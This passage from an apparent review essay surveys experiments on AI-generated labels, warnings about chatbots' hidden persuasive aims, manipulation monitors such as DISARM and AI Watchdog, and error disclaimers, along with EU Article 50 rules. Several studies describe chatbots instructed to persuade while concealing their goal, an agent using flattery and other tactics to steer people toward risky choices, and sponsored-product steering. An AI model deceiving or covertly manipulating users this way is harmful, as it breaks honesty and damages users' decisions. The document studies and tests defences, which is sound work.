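The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It had much the same effect on a version that presented only the benefits of the policy, where some doubt would have been reasonable, as on a version that gave both sides.

Interest in learning more about the policy also fell slightly, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. General concern about misinformation in online news barely changed (−0.014 points on a five-point scale, p = 0.742). A rough confidence interval from these figures excludes a rise of more than about 0.07 points, so the null result is fairly informative. Wang and colleagues contrast this result with earlier research in which labels calling a text misinformation also lowered trust in unrelated information. But their question was about worry, and they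 did not ask participants to judge any other news, so the labels could have slightly lowered trust in other articles without making readers more worried.

Support for basic income did not change detectably either. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group without an article, so they could not tell whether the article had persuaded anyone. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports clearer evidence from an American experiment. Policy messages changed the views of more than 1,500 participants by almost 10 percentage points, and it made no difference whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer. Most participants believed the labels. People can apparently accept that AI wrote an argument and still find it convincing, much as viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments relied on a confession they knew was fake.

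Half of Wang's participants read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism before they read the article. The explanation alone had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy, but it reduced the drop caused by the label from 0.24 points to 0.08, by a rough calculation. Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse. The result suggests that unfamiliarity caused some of the doubt, although they tested many such combinations and one could reach significance by chance. In their sample, 53% of the people who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it or were unsure. Far more people have used it since, so the same label might reduce an article's credibility less now.

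### A nutrition text that most readers took at face value

Health advice is a harder case, because people who doubt good advice may harm their health. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults one of three short texts, about diets, dietary supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all three, and a nutritional scientist had confirmed they were correct. About half of the participants saw a note directly below the text saying that ChatGPT, "an artificial intelligence", had written it. The others saw no source.

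The label made little difference. Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 on a seven-point scale with the label and 5.38 without it (p = .061). The label also had no significant effect on ratings of interest and comprehensibility, or on people's intentions to follow or share the advice.

The PsyPost news article *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) summarizes the experiment accurately, but its headline is too definite. Participants rated the labeled text 0.14 standard deviations less trustworthy, a difference as large as the effect of the "AI-Generated" label in Wittenberg's first experiment. The confidence interval runs from practically no effect to a drop of 0.28. When König and colleagues included 54 people who had asked for their answers not to be used, the difference became statistically significant (p = .030). The German result is therefore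 compatible with a small loss of trust like those in the larger experiments.

Many participants also seem to have missed the label. Of the 383 people who received it, only 159 (41.5%) recalled that the text had mentioned any source, and 135 (35%) named ChatGPT or AI. König and colleagues asked about this after participants had rated the text and summarized it for a friend, so some may have read the label and forgotten it. The participants came from an online panel and may have read carelessly, but people scrolling through a feed are unlikely to be more attentive. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they had overlooked the banner at first.

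If only the 35% who could name AI as the source reacted to the label, the average difference of 0.17 points would mean a loss of about half a point among them. König and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between people who recalled a source and people who did not. However, these groups were not randomly assigned, and people with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify AI as the source.

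The same problem affects a finding about sharing. Among people shown a label, willingness to share averaged 3.34 for those who recalled a source and 3.83 for those who did not. Part of this gap probably reflects what kind of person notices a source, rather than reluctance caused by the label. The people who missed the label were more willing to share than the group without one, who averaged 3.61, and a label they had not noticed could hardly have caused that difference.

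People also tend to leave out the AI label when they retell what they have read. When participants drafted a WhatsApp message about the text, only 17 of 569 messages mentioned AI. König and colleagues describe this as 3% of the people who noticed the label, but the 569 include everyone who wrote a message, about half of whom were shown no label. Among those who noticed the label, the share could be as high as one in six. Even at that rate, most friends receiving these messages would not have learned that the advice came from a chatbot.

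The label had little effect, which was good in this case because the texts were accurate. A label that readers overlook would do just as little to protect them from a wrong text. König and colleagues deliberately avoided spreading false health information, so their experiment cannot show whether readers would pay more attention to the source if the advice seemed odd.

### What a missing label suggests

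Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. If a platform labels some posts as false, users may assume that it has checked the others and found them accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Wittenberg and colleagues describe a similar risk with AI labels, "implied authenticity", in which people assume an unlabelled picture is genuine.

Some of this inference is reasonable. If 200 of the 1,000 posts in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels 80% of those and nothing else, only 40 of the 840 unlabelled posts are AI-made. That is under 5%, compared with 20% of the whole feed. A user is right to think that an unlabelled post is probably not AI-made, but wrong to conclude from this that it is probably true, because the unlabelled posts also include every falsehood that people produced without AI.

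The 40 AI-made posts without a label may also be more deceptive than average, because someone spreading a fabricated recording has more reason than an open user of AI to remove a mark or choose software that adds none. More complete labelling leaves fewer fakes unlabelled, but it makes each remaining one look more trustworthy.

Wittenberg and colleagues could not test whether labels make people trust unlabeled content more, because each of their participants saw a single post. They cite Altay and Gilardi's research as evidence against this effect. In one condition of that research, only half of the AI-made headlines were labeled, so participants had the chance to treat the others as more reliable. But an experiment lasting a few minutes may not be enough to rule the effect out, because people might start to rely on missing labels only after months on a platform that labels most AI-made content.

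Platforms can also label the wrong items, for example when a detector mistakes a photograph for a synthetic image. Altay and Gilardi found that wrongly labeling true, human-written headlines as AI-generated made people doubt them.

### The European rules in late 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) divides the duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that has had no human review or editorial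 control. They must also tell people about systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

The duty to add machine-readable marks was the only labelling duty that took effect later for some systems. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus gave providers whose systems were on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. All these labelling duties now apply, but the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) reported on 2 December that the EU was still developing common technical standards for the marks.

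The law does not require a visible label on all AI-generated content. Readers cannot see a machine-readable mark unless a platform or browser displays it. Standard editing, such as correcting spelling, is exempt from marking. Obviously artistic or satirical deepfakes need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work, according to the copy of the article in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Publishers do not have to disclose AI-generated text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The experiments on labels therefore apply directly to deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text, and to other content only where platforms turn the hidden marks into visible labels.

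### Labelling accurate and misleading content alike

The marking duty and the duty to disclose unreviewed text apply whether or not the content is accurate. Suppose that a visible label makes 5% of readers stop believing an item, whether it is true or false, and that 1,000 people each read one labelled item. If 10% of the items are false, the label stops 5 people from believing something false and 45 from believing something true. As with Warning B, the balance improves as false items become more common. If believing a falsehood and doubting a truth are equally harmful, such a label is useful only when more than half of the labelled items are false.

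The case for labels is strongest for deepfakes, which are not evidence of what they appear to show, and weaker for text. A rule that put a visible label on every AI-assisted article would probably make readers trust accurate journalism somewhat less, and it would not help them find the errors.

The exemption for reviewed text partly avoids this. Altay and Gilardi's participants assumed that no human had supervised headlines labeled "AI-generated". Under Article 50, publishers must disclose AI-generated text only when nobody has reviewed it, so this assumption will usually be right and some extra doubt may be justified. The rule also gives publishers a reason to have a person check the text, since a label could reduce readers' trust. But it may tempt careless publishers to claim reviews they never did. Cautious publishers may label reviewed articles just to be safe, which would lead readers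 to doubt some of the most carefully checked ones.

The European Commission intends these duties to build trust in the information people encounter. None of these experiments found that an AI label made people trust the labelled content more, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that labels eased people's general concern about misinformation. But the losses of trust were mostly small, and the evidence does not suggest that labels make people distrust everything. As labels become common, readers may notice them even less.

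More informative wording might help. A label could state what AI contributed and whether an editor checked the result, which would correct the assumption that Altay and Gilardi identified. For images, a platform could state only the origin of harmless content and add "could mislead people" where fact-checkers have found a problem, since the two statements together lowered belief most in Wittenberg's second experiment. Researchers would need to test both labels in a feed that includes accurate AI-made images to find out whether people would use the difference between them.

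## Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them

An "AI-generated" label above a chat window shows users that they are talking to an AI, but not what its operator wants. A company or campaign can instruct a chatbot to change users' minds, and users normally can't read those instructions. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether warning people about a chatbot's hidden purpose makes them harder to persuade. It is less clear whether the same warning would also make them ignore a chatbot's good advice.

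### A label about AI and a disclosure of purpose

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared these two kinds of notice in late July 2026, days before the EU's labelling duties took effect. They asked 1,500 UK adults to rate their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then talked to a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

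Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the label alone and 6.3 points with the instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably failed because people already knew what it said. In every group, 98–99% knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label thought they had seen one.

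People who had read the instructions reported arguing against the chatbot more. They found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it.

The disclosure revealed the chatbot's purpose, its method and the order to conceal its goal all at once, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot say which of these mattered. The order to conceal may explain much of the drop in persuasion, because it shows bad faith. A campaign that openly announced its purpose would have no such order to disclose, so its notice might weaken persuasion less.

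### A general warning before a political conversation

The participants in that experiment learned about the particular chatbot they were using. In practice, a government or school would not know which chatbots have such instructions, so it could give only a general warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a general warning on 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

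The 1,992 people in Study 1 discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either factual or emotional arguments. They answered four questions about building and zoning and chose whether $100 should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that supports zoning reform. The 1,216 people in Study 2 each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage or keep the death penalty. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view. For people who started near the middle of the scale, it took a randomly chosen side.

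Before the chat, some participants read a general warning that chatbots can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. It said that chatbots sometimes make unintentional mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, in which case they may present only one side of an issue. In Study 2, another group read the same warning and also learned that their chatbot had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the question they would discuss.

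The general warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.81 points out of 100 in Study 1 and by 3.23 points in Study 2, where the result narrowly missed significance (p = .053). The specific warning reduced it by 3.50 points (p = .046). The two warnings did not differ significantly (p = .86), but this doesn't show that they work equally well. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, either could be better by about three points, which is as large as the effect of the warnings.

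Orchinik and Rand combined the two studies and found that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). More people dropped out of Study 2 after the specific warning (11.6%) than without a warning (7.9%), but leaving out the specific-warning group hardly changed the result.

### Why "half" may be too simple

The effect looks smaller when the same data are measured in points. Warnings reduced the pooled average shift by 2.06 points, while people who read no warning shifted by 8.42 points on average. That is a reduction of about 24%, half the headline figure.

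The figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument, then averaged the percentages. Suppose a warning cuts a shift of 4 points to 2 on one topic, and a shift of 12 points to 9 on another. The reductions are 50% and 25%, which average 37.5%, but the warning has removed only 5 points out of 16, or 31%. A topic on which the chatbot barely changed anyone's mind can therefore contribute a large percentage. The pooled analysis also gives more weight to more precise estimates, and those most precise in points are not always the most precise in percentages. The baseline is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34 points, because the chatbots changed people's views much more in some conditions than in others.

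Averaging percentages can also exaggerate the effect. Study 2 divided its participants among 15 topics and three conditions, which left about 27 people in each combination. If the unwarned group for one topic happens to shift a lot, the warning appears to have prevented more. The percentage for that topic also appears more precise, so it counts for more in the average.

On the other hand, the warning may have stopped more than 24% of the real persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Because the chatbots argued against people's initial views, this drift looks like persuasion, and a warning cannot prevent it. The warning clearly weakened the chatbots' influence, but "a quarter to a half" describes the measured reduction better than "half".

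### Trust in AI and trust in good advice

Orchinik and Rand also asked participants how much they trusted generative AI before and after the conversation. The warning lowered trust by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69). This is fairly good evidence against a large, immediate loss of trust. Orchinik and Rand take the result as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion.

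That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance implies that people can report the same trust in AI as before and still reject more of its advice. The experiment would have had to offer good advice to detect this, but every chatbot in both studies had instructions to persuade. Participants would resist such a chatbot whether they had learned to notice one-sided arguments or had decided to ignore all chatbots. Studies of fake news that show people only fakes have the same problem.

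The results are even harder to interpret because the questions were political and had no agreed answer, and some of the chatbots' arguments may have been accurate. Someone unmoved by a sound argument about zoning has not necessarily shown better judgement than someone who changes their mind. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that future research should test whether warnings also weaken beneficial persuasion, such as when a chatbot corrects a false belief.

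### Why knowledge of a motive makes people resist

Both experiments draw on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them. When they recognise such an attempt, they stop taking the message as plain information and consider what the speaker wants from them. On this view, a notice works if it reveals a purpose people didn't know about. This fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that people who had read the instructions were 0.71 points more aware, on a seven-point scale, that someone had tried to persuade them, while the AI label did not significantly increase this awareness.

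Psychologists studied such warnings long before chatbots. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined 17 studies in which some people learned beforehand that they would receive a message against their existing views. Afterward, warned people agreed with the message less than unwarned people did, by 0.38 standard deviations. All but one of the studies found a difference in this direction. William Benoit's earlier analysis of 12 studies also found that warnings produced resistance (r = .18).

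The warnings did not stop persuasion altogether. In seven studies, warned people still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who never received the message. In the chatbot experiments, people also shifted less after a warning, but they still shifted.

Before the message arrived, however, warnings often had the opposite effect. In 20 studies that measured attitudes then, warned people had already moved towards the message by 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn suggest that people did not want to feel gullible, so they changed their minds a little in advance to make the message's later effect look smaller. In the chatbot experiments, the same concern might lead participants who have just read about manipulation to report less change than the conversation produced. The charity donation in Study 1 is a partial safeguard because it involved real money,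 but Orchinik and Rand combined it with the attitude questions in their main analysis.

Researchers have two main explanations for the resistance. According to reactance theory, people resent a threat to their freedom to hold an opinion and reject the message to defend that freedom, with little thought about its content. The other explanation is that a warning prompts them to look for counterarguments. The British results fit counterarguing better, since participants argued back more without becoming angrier. Older research also suggests that resistance takes some thought. In four of five experiments in which researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, the warning produced no resistance.

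Neither explanation implies that warnings improve judgement. A person who sets out to find fault with an argument can do so whether it is good or bad. If warnings mainly helped people see through bad arguments, they should work better against weak messages than against strong ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant evidence that argument strength changed the effect of a warning. This is weak evidence, because 17 studies are too few to detect a modest difference.

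### Influence that does not look like an argument

If resisting persuasion depends on arguing back, warnings should work less well when an AI system makes no argument to rebut. Two sets of experiments support this idea, although neither tested it directly.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people use either a search engine or a chatbot to choose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted such books. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Shoppers may see nothing wrong with a sponsored book that sounds enjoyable, and little reason to look further when the chatbot seems helpful.

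*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that warning people directly about bias did not reduce an AI writing tool's influence on their attitudes. In the study, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with a tool whose suggested words favoured one side. The tool's users moved towards its position whether they were warned before the task, after it or not at all. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, lead researcher Williams-Ceci says the team was very surprised when the advance warning failed. Most participants had thought the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

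The suggestions influenced people more when they came through the tool than when they appeared as ordinary text, which suggests that people were partly persuaded by their own writing. A warning about someone else's arguments may not help much once a writer has accepted a suggestion and regards the sentence as their own.

### Pointing out manipulation during the conversation

A warning given before a conversation cannot identify which replies deserve suspicion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface, DISARM, designed to do so by marking individual replies during the chat.

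In their experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI agent for advice on a topic they chose. The agent had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. All participants talked to the same agent, but only 238 had DISARM.

After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupted these participants to warn them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under any reply that used a manipulative tactic identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might influence them and the hidden incentive behind it. They could also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that counted the flagged replies and described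 how a healthier assistant would have behaved.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because participants discussed statements they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. Some of the movement in both groups may therefore have had nothing to do with the agent, but this would not explain the 12-point gap between them.

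The DISARM interface also lowered people's opinion of the agent. On a seven-point scale, belief in the agent's good intentions averaged 3.51 with DISARM and 5.02 without it. Participants with DISARM rated the agent as less ethical, reliable, sincere and capable, and its advice as more biased. But they rarely confronted it about its motives (in under 5% of their messages), and disputed the content of its advice about six times as often.

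These lower ratings were deserved because the agent was manipulating people. But no group talked to an honest agent, so the experiment cannot show whether DISARM users would have trusted an honest one more.

Smith and colleagues did not test false alerts either. DISARM took its tags from the tactic the agent planned before writing each reply. A real monitoring tool would not have access to the plans of another company's chatbot and would have to judge from the text alone. When the researchers tried this with a language model, its judgments barely matched those of two human reviewers (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). A tool built on that model would attach many of its tags to innocent replies.

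The study also found a hint of wider distrust. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups over the course of the study, but by the end everyone had learned about the agent's hidden aim. Belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell 0.32 standard deviations further among people who had used DISARM. Orchinik and Rand's warning had no comparable effect on their broader measure of trust, perhaps because it did not expose a chatbot's attempt to persuade as it happened.

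### A watchdog that sometimes barks at nothing

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a monitoring program that, unlike DISARM, had to detect manipulation from the text. It appears as an animated dog beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects one of five patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user did not raise, and encouraging harmful behaviour.

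The researchers divided 150 Americans into five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a presentation about social media, and the chatbot used each pattern once per task. One group had no help. Two groups learned about the patterns beforehand, and one of these also practised writing a manipulative message. The other two received alerts during the chat. One of them could dismiss the alerts, while the other had to answer them in writing before continuing.

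| | Followed the chatbot's steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live alerts, dismissable | 53.7% |
| Live alerts, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts reduced compliance significantly (p = .004). With 30 people per group, this does not show that they work better than the other approaches. The two briefings came close to significance (both p = .073), and the two kinds of live alert did not differ significantly from each other.

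The clearest benefit came when people chose between two hotels and the chatbot favoured the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who received alerts they could dismiss. The other results are harder to judge, because a suggestion that follows a compliment can still be a good one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also counted unanswered decisions as resistance, and participants left 18% of the final decisions in the two tasks unanswered.

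The alerts did not make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups did not differ significantly. People may have ignored the flag button because using it was optional. But if the alerts simply made people warier of every suggestion, that would also lower compliance without improving recognition.

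Nearly a third of the alerts in this experiment's dismissable group were false, if every alert on a supposedly neutral reply counts as a mistake. Each person in the group saw 28 replies, 10 of which were meant to be manipulative. On average, the program missed 1.3 of those 10 and raised about four alerts on the other 18. Human reviewers found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly neutral replies they checked, so few of the alerts on those replies can have been correct by luck.

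Participants also made choices after some of the neutral replies. Comparing those choices between groups could show whether alerts made people reject harmless suggestions too, but the published results cover only the steered decisions.

### An experiment with an honest chatbot

The closest test of warnings about an honest chatbot is DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They had ChatGPT argue truthfully against economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Warnings that it was biased against the participant's own party made it 23–28% less persuasive. An even-handed caution that AI can be biased had no detectable effect, although the results don't rule out a reduction of up to about a sixth. This suggests that some warnings make good advice less persuasive and that the wording matters. But no participant talked to a dishonest chatbot,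 so the experiment didn't test whether warnings protect people from deception.

Measuring how a warning affects trust in both honest and manipulative chatbots would take four groups. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive a warning or no warning, and to use an honest or a manipulative chatbot. The task should have a checkable answer, such as which of two loans is cheaper. The honest chatbot would recommend the cheaper loan and the manipulative one would recommend the more expensive loan, with equal confidence and at similar length. The main result would be the share of people in each group who follow the advice.

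The table shows two hypothetical outcomes. As with Warnings A and B in the worked example, one warning improves people's judgement and the other only makes them more doubtful.

| Share who follow the advice | No warning | Better judgement | More doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chatbot | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Manipulative chatbot | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The warning that only adds doubt leads 17% of people to reject advice from an honest chatbot that they would otherwise have followed. People's ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) stays at about 0.59 with this warning, whereas the other warning raises it to 1.09. As with news, these rejections matter more when manipulation is rarer.

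Such an experiment would need roughly 630 people, about half as many as took part in Orchinik and Rand's Study 2, to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern in the "better judgement" column. If the warning's effects for the two chatbots differed by only 10 percentage points instead of 20, it would need about 2,500.

The general warning that Orchinik and Rand used would suit this design because it is true whichever chatbot a person gets. Telling users of the honest chatbot that it had orders to mislead them would be false, but the effect is also worth testing because a faulty detector makes the same mistake. For an interface like DISARM, researchers could add tags to an honest chatbot's replies at the error rate of a real detector and measure how much good advice users reject.

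A more demanding version would use a single assistant that gives accurate advice on most topics and slanted advice on one, which is closer to the problem of a hidden aim. A useful warning would make people check the slanted topic more carefully while still relying on the assistant for the rest. A week later, researchers could offer advice from a different, honest assistant to see whether any extra doubt had spread to it.

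## Disclaimers, stated limits and feedback: relying on an assistant that errs

An assistant can mislead its users simply by being wrong, without any hidden purpose. Errors are easier to study than slanted political arguments, because researchers can choose questions with known answers and count how often people follow right and wrong advice. Companies usually respond with a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Researchers have tested such notices, and have also tested telling people where a system fails and letting them find out which of its answers were right.

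### An adviser that was wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with AI advisers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers mainly measured how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

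The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison because it randomly assigned who learned the right answer after each conversation. It left out the half-right adviser. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser's answer was always wrong. These are the shares of students who switched to that wrong answer after a conversation with GPT-4.5.

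| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed the bad adviser 10 points more often than the good one, a difference that could easily be chance. The first two experiments found the same pattern with questions that students were unsure about. With feedback, 95% switched to the adviser's answer when the adviser had always been right, and 61% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

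But feedback protected some students and misled others. It cut switching from 48% to 21% among students whose adviser had been wrong, and raised it from 38% to 67% among those whose adviser had been right. The second group gave up a correct answer, held with about 95% confidence, because the adviser had earned their trust on other questions. In Lee and See's terms, their trust matched the adviser's record, but they could not tell which of its answers to trust.

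People's opinions of the adviser were a poor guide to whether they followed it. In the first experiment, students who had seen it fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed it on the last question. Some of this was guesswork, since the students were so unsure of their own answers that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Students without feedback still noticed some errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet resisting its wrong answers did not make them warier of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

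### What the participants already knew

Every participant had read a general caution in the instructions for the conversations: "The advisor may not always be correct." The instructions also asked people to think critically about what the advisor told them, and the consent form mentioned that the study required some deception.

The results therefore show that people can read a caution similar to a chatbot disclaimer and still trust a consistently wrong adviser as much as a consistently right one. Every group received the caution, so the results do not show whether it had an effect, and people might have switched even more often without it. The consent form supports even weaker conclusions, because deception in a psychology experiment can concern almost anything and nobody learned in advance that the adviser had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. Even students who knew that the adviser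 had been wrong four times rated honest error and an instruction to mislead about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

### Disclaimers beside right and wrong advice

Measuring a disclaimer's effect requires a comparison group that doesn't see one. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) added a disclaimer to advice from GPT-4o, and in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) put a warning on answers from GPT-3.5. Both models are now old. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested that notice on medical students, and in *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied where a disclaimer appeared. Ventura and colleagues disclosed the limits of a system that classifies skin lesions.

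The table shows whether each warning or disclosure made people more likely to reject wrong advice, right advice or both. Each pair of percentages gives the share who rejected the advice with the intervention, then without it. The last two rows show the effect of feedback in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues.

| | More wrong advice rejected? | More right advice rejected? |
|---|---|---|
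| Bo and colleagues, disclaimer, logic questions | Possibly: 56%, 44% (p = .05) | No sign of it: 29%, 34% (p = .2) |
| Bo and colleagues, disclaimer, estimates | Unclear: 47%, 39% (p = .1) | Unclear: 26%, 20% (p = .2) |
| Nahar and colleagues, warning | Ratings only: false answers seemed less accurate | Ratings only: no change for true answers |
| Kıyak and colleagues, notice | Not tested, as no advice was clearly wrong | Not tested, as no advice was clearly right |
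| Todkar, disclaimer | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ventura and colleagues, stated limits | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jones and colleagues, feedback on a bad adviser | Yes: 79%, 52% | Not tested |
| Jones and colleagues, feedback on a good adviser | No, less: 33%, 62% | Not tested |

Only the experiment by Bo and colleagues answers both questions by measuring people's decisions. They gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions each from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars, and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans the jars held. People answered alone, read the assistant's advice and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time. The disclaimer asked users to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem.

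On the logic questions, the disclaimer resembles Warning A in the worked example. People's ability to separate right advice from wrong (d′), calculated from the published rates, rises from 0.26 to 0.70. On the estimates, it resembles Warning B, with d′ at 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it. The calculation for the estimates counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. A looser or stricter definition makes the disclaimer look slightly better, but the improvement is still not significant.

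The good result on the logic questions is fragile. Bo and colleagues found that the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of the rate at which people followed right advice to the rate at which they followed wrong advice (p = .04). This was the only significant result among twelve such comparisons across three interventions, and it came from two questions. The disclaimer did not significantly change how many final answers were correct.

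The other two interventions mostly added doubt. One highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, which are not necessarily the claims most likely to be false. On the logic questions, this raised the share of people who rejected wrong advice from 44% to 62%. The share who rejected right advice also rose, from 34% to 48%, though this increase was not significant. The other intervention left the last step of the calculation to the reader. On the estimates, this raised the share who ignored the advice completely from 9% to 33% when it would have helped them, and from 15% to 43% when it would not have.

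How much harm such doubt does depends on how often the assistant errs. If the disclaimer's effects on the estimates are real, and 50 of 1,000 pieces of advice that conflict with a user's own view are wrong, the disclaimer leads the user to reject about 4 more pieces of wrong advice and 57 more pieces of right advice. The two numbers would be equal only if about 43% of the advice were wrong, which is close to the error rate in the experiment but not to the rate most people encounter with a current assistant. A disclaimer that worked as it seemed to on the logic questions would not do this harm.

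### A warning that sharpened ratings

The strongest evidence in favour of general warnings comes from Nahar and colleagues. They had ChatGPT answer everyday questions truthfully and then rewrite each answer with a small or a large fabrication. In one set, something white became pale violet in the mild version and neon green in the extreme one, which also described the fact as a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Each of 419 Americans rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a five-point scale. Half of them saw every answer with a notice that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

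The notice lowered the average rating of mildly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and of very false ones from 2.56 to 2.30. True answers stayed at about 4.0, and a rough confidence interval rules out a drop of more than about 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the notice did not make people doubt everything.

A general notice doesn't show which answers are false, so it must have made people use what they already knew. Nahar and colleagues made this easier by avoiding obscure topics, and a reader who knows the true answer has little reason to doubt it after a warning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham made a similar objection to the well-known true headlines in the Bad News survey. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they have less knowledge to use when a warning prompts them to judge its answers. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were also false, and participants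 had to rate each one, which people don't normally do in a chat. The notice did not detectably change how often they chose to "like" or share false answers.

### Does the standard ChatGPT notice fail?

Kıyak and colleagues tested a notice that many users see, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". They gave 186 medical students three case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read a message attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

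The result is less certain than the paper's title suggests when it says that such warnings "fail". The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of diagnoses change without a notice, that range corresponds to about 8% to 32% with one, so the notice could have roughly halved the students' use of the advice or doubled it.
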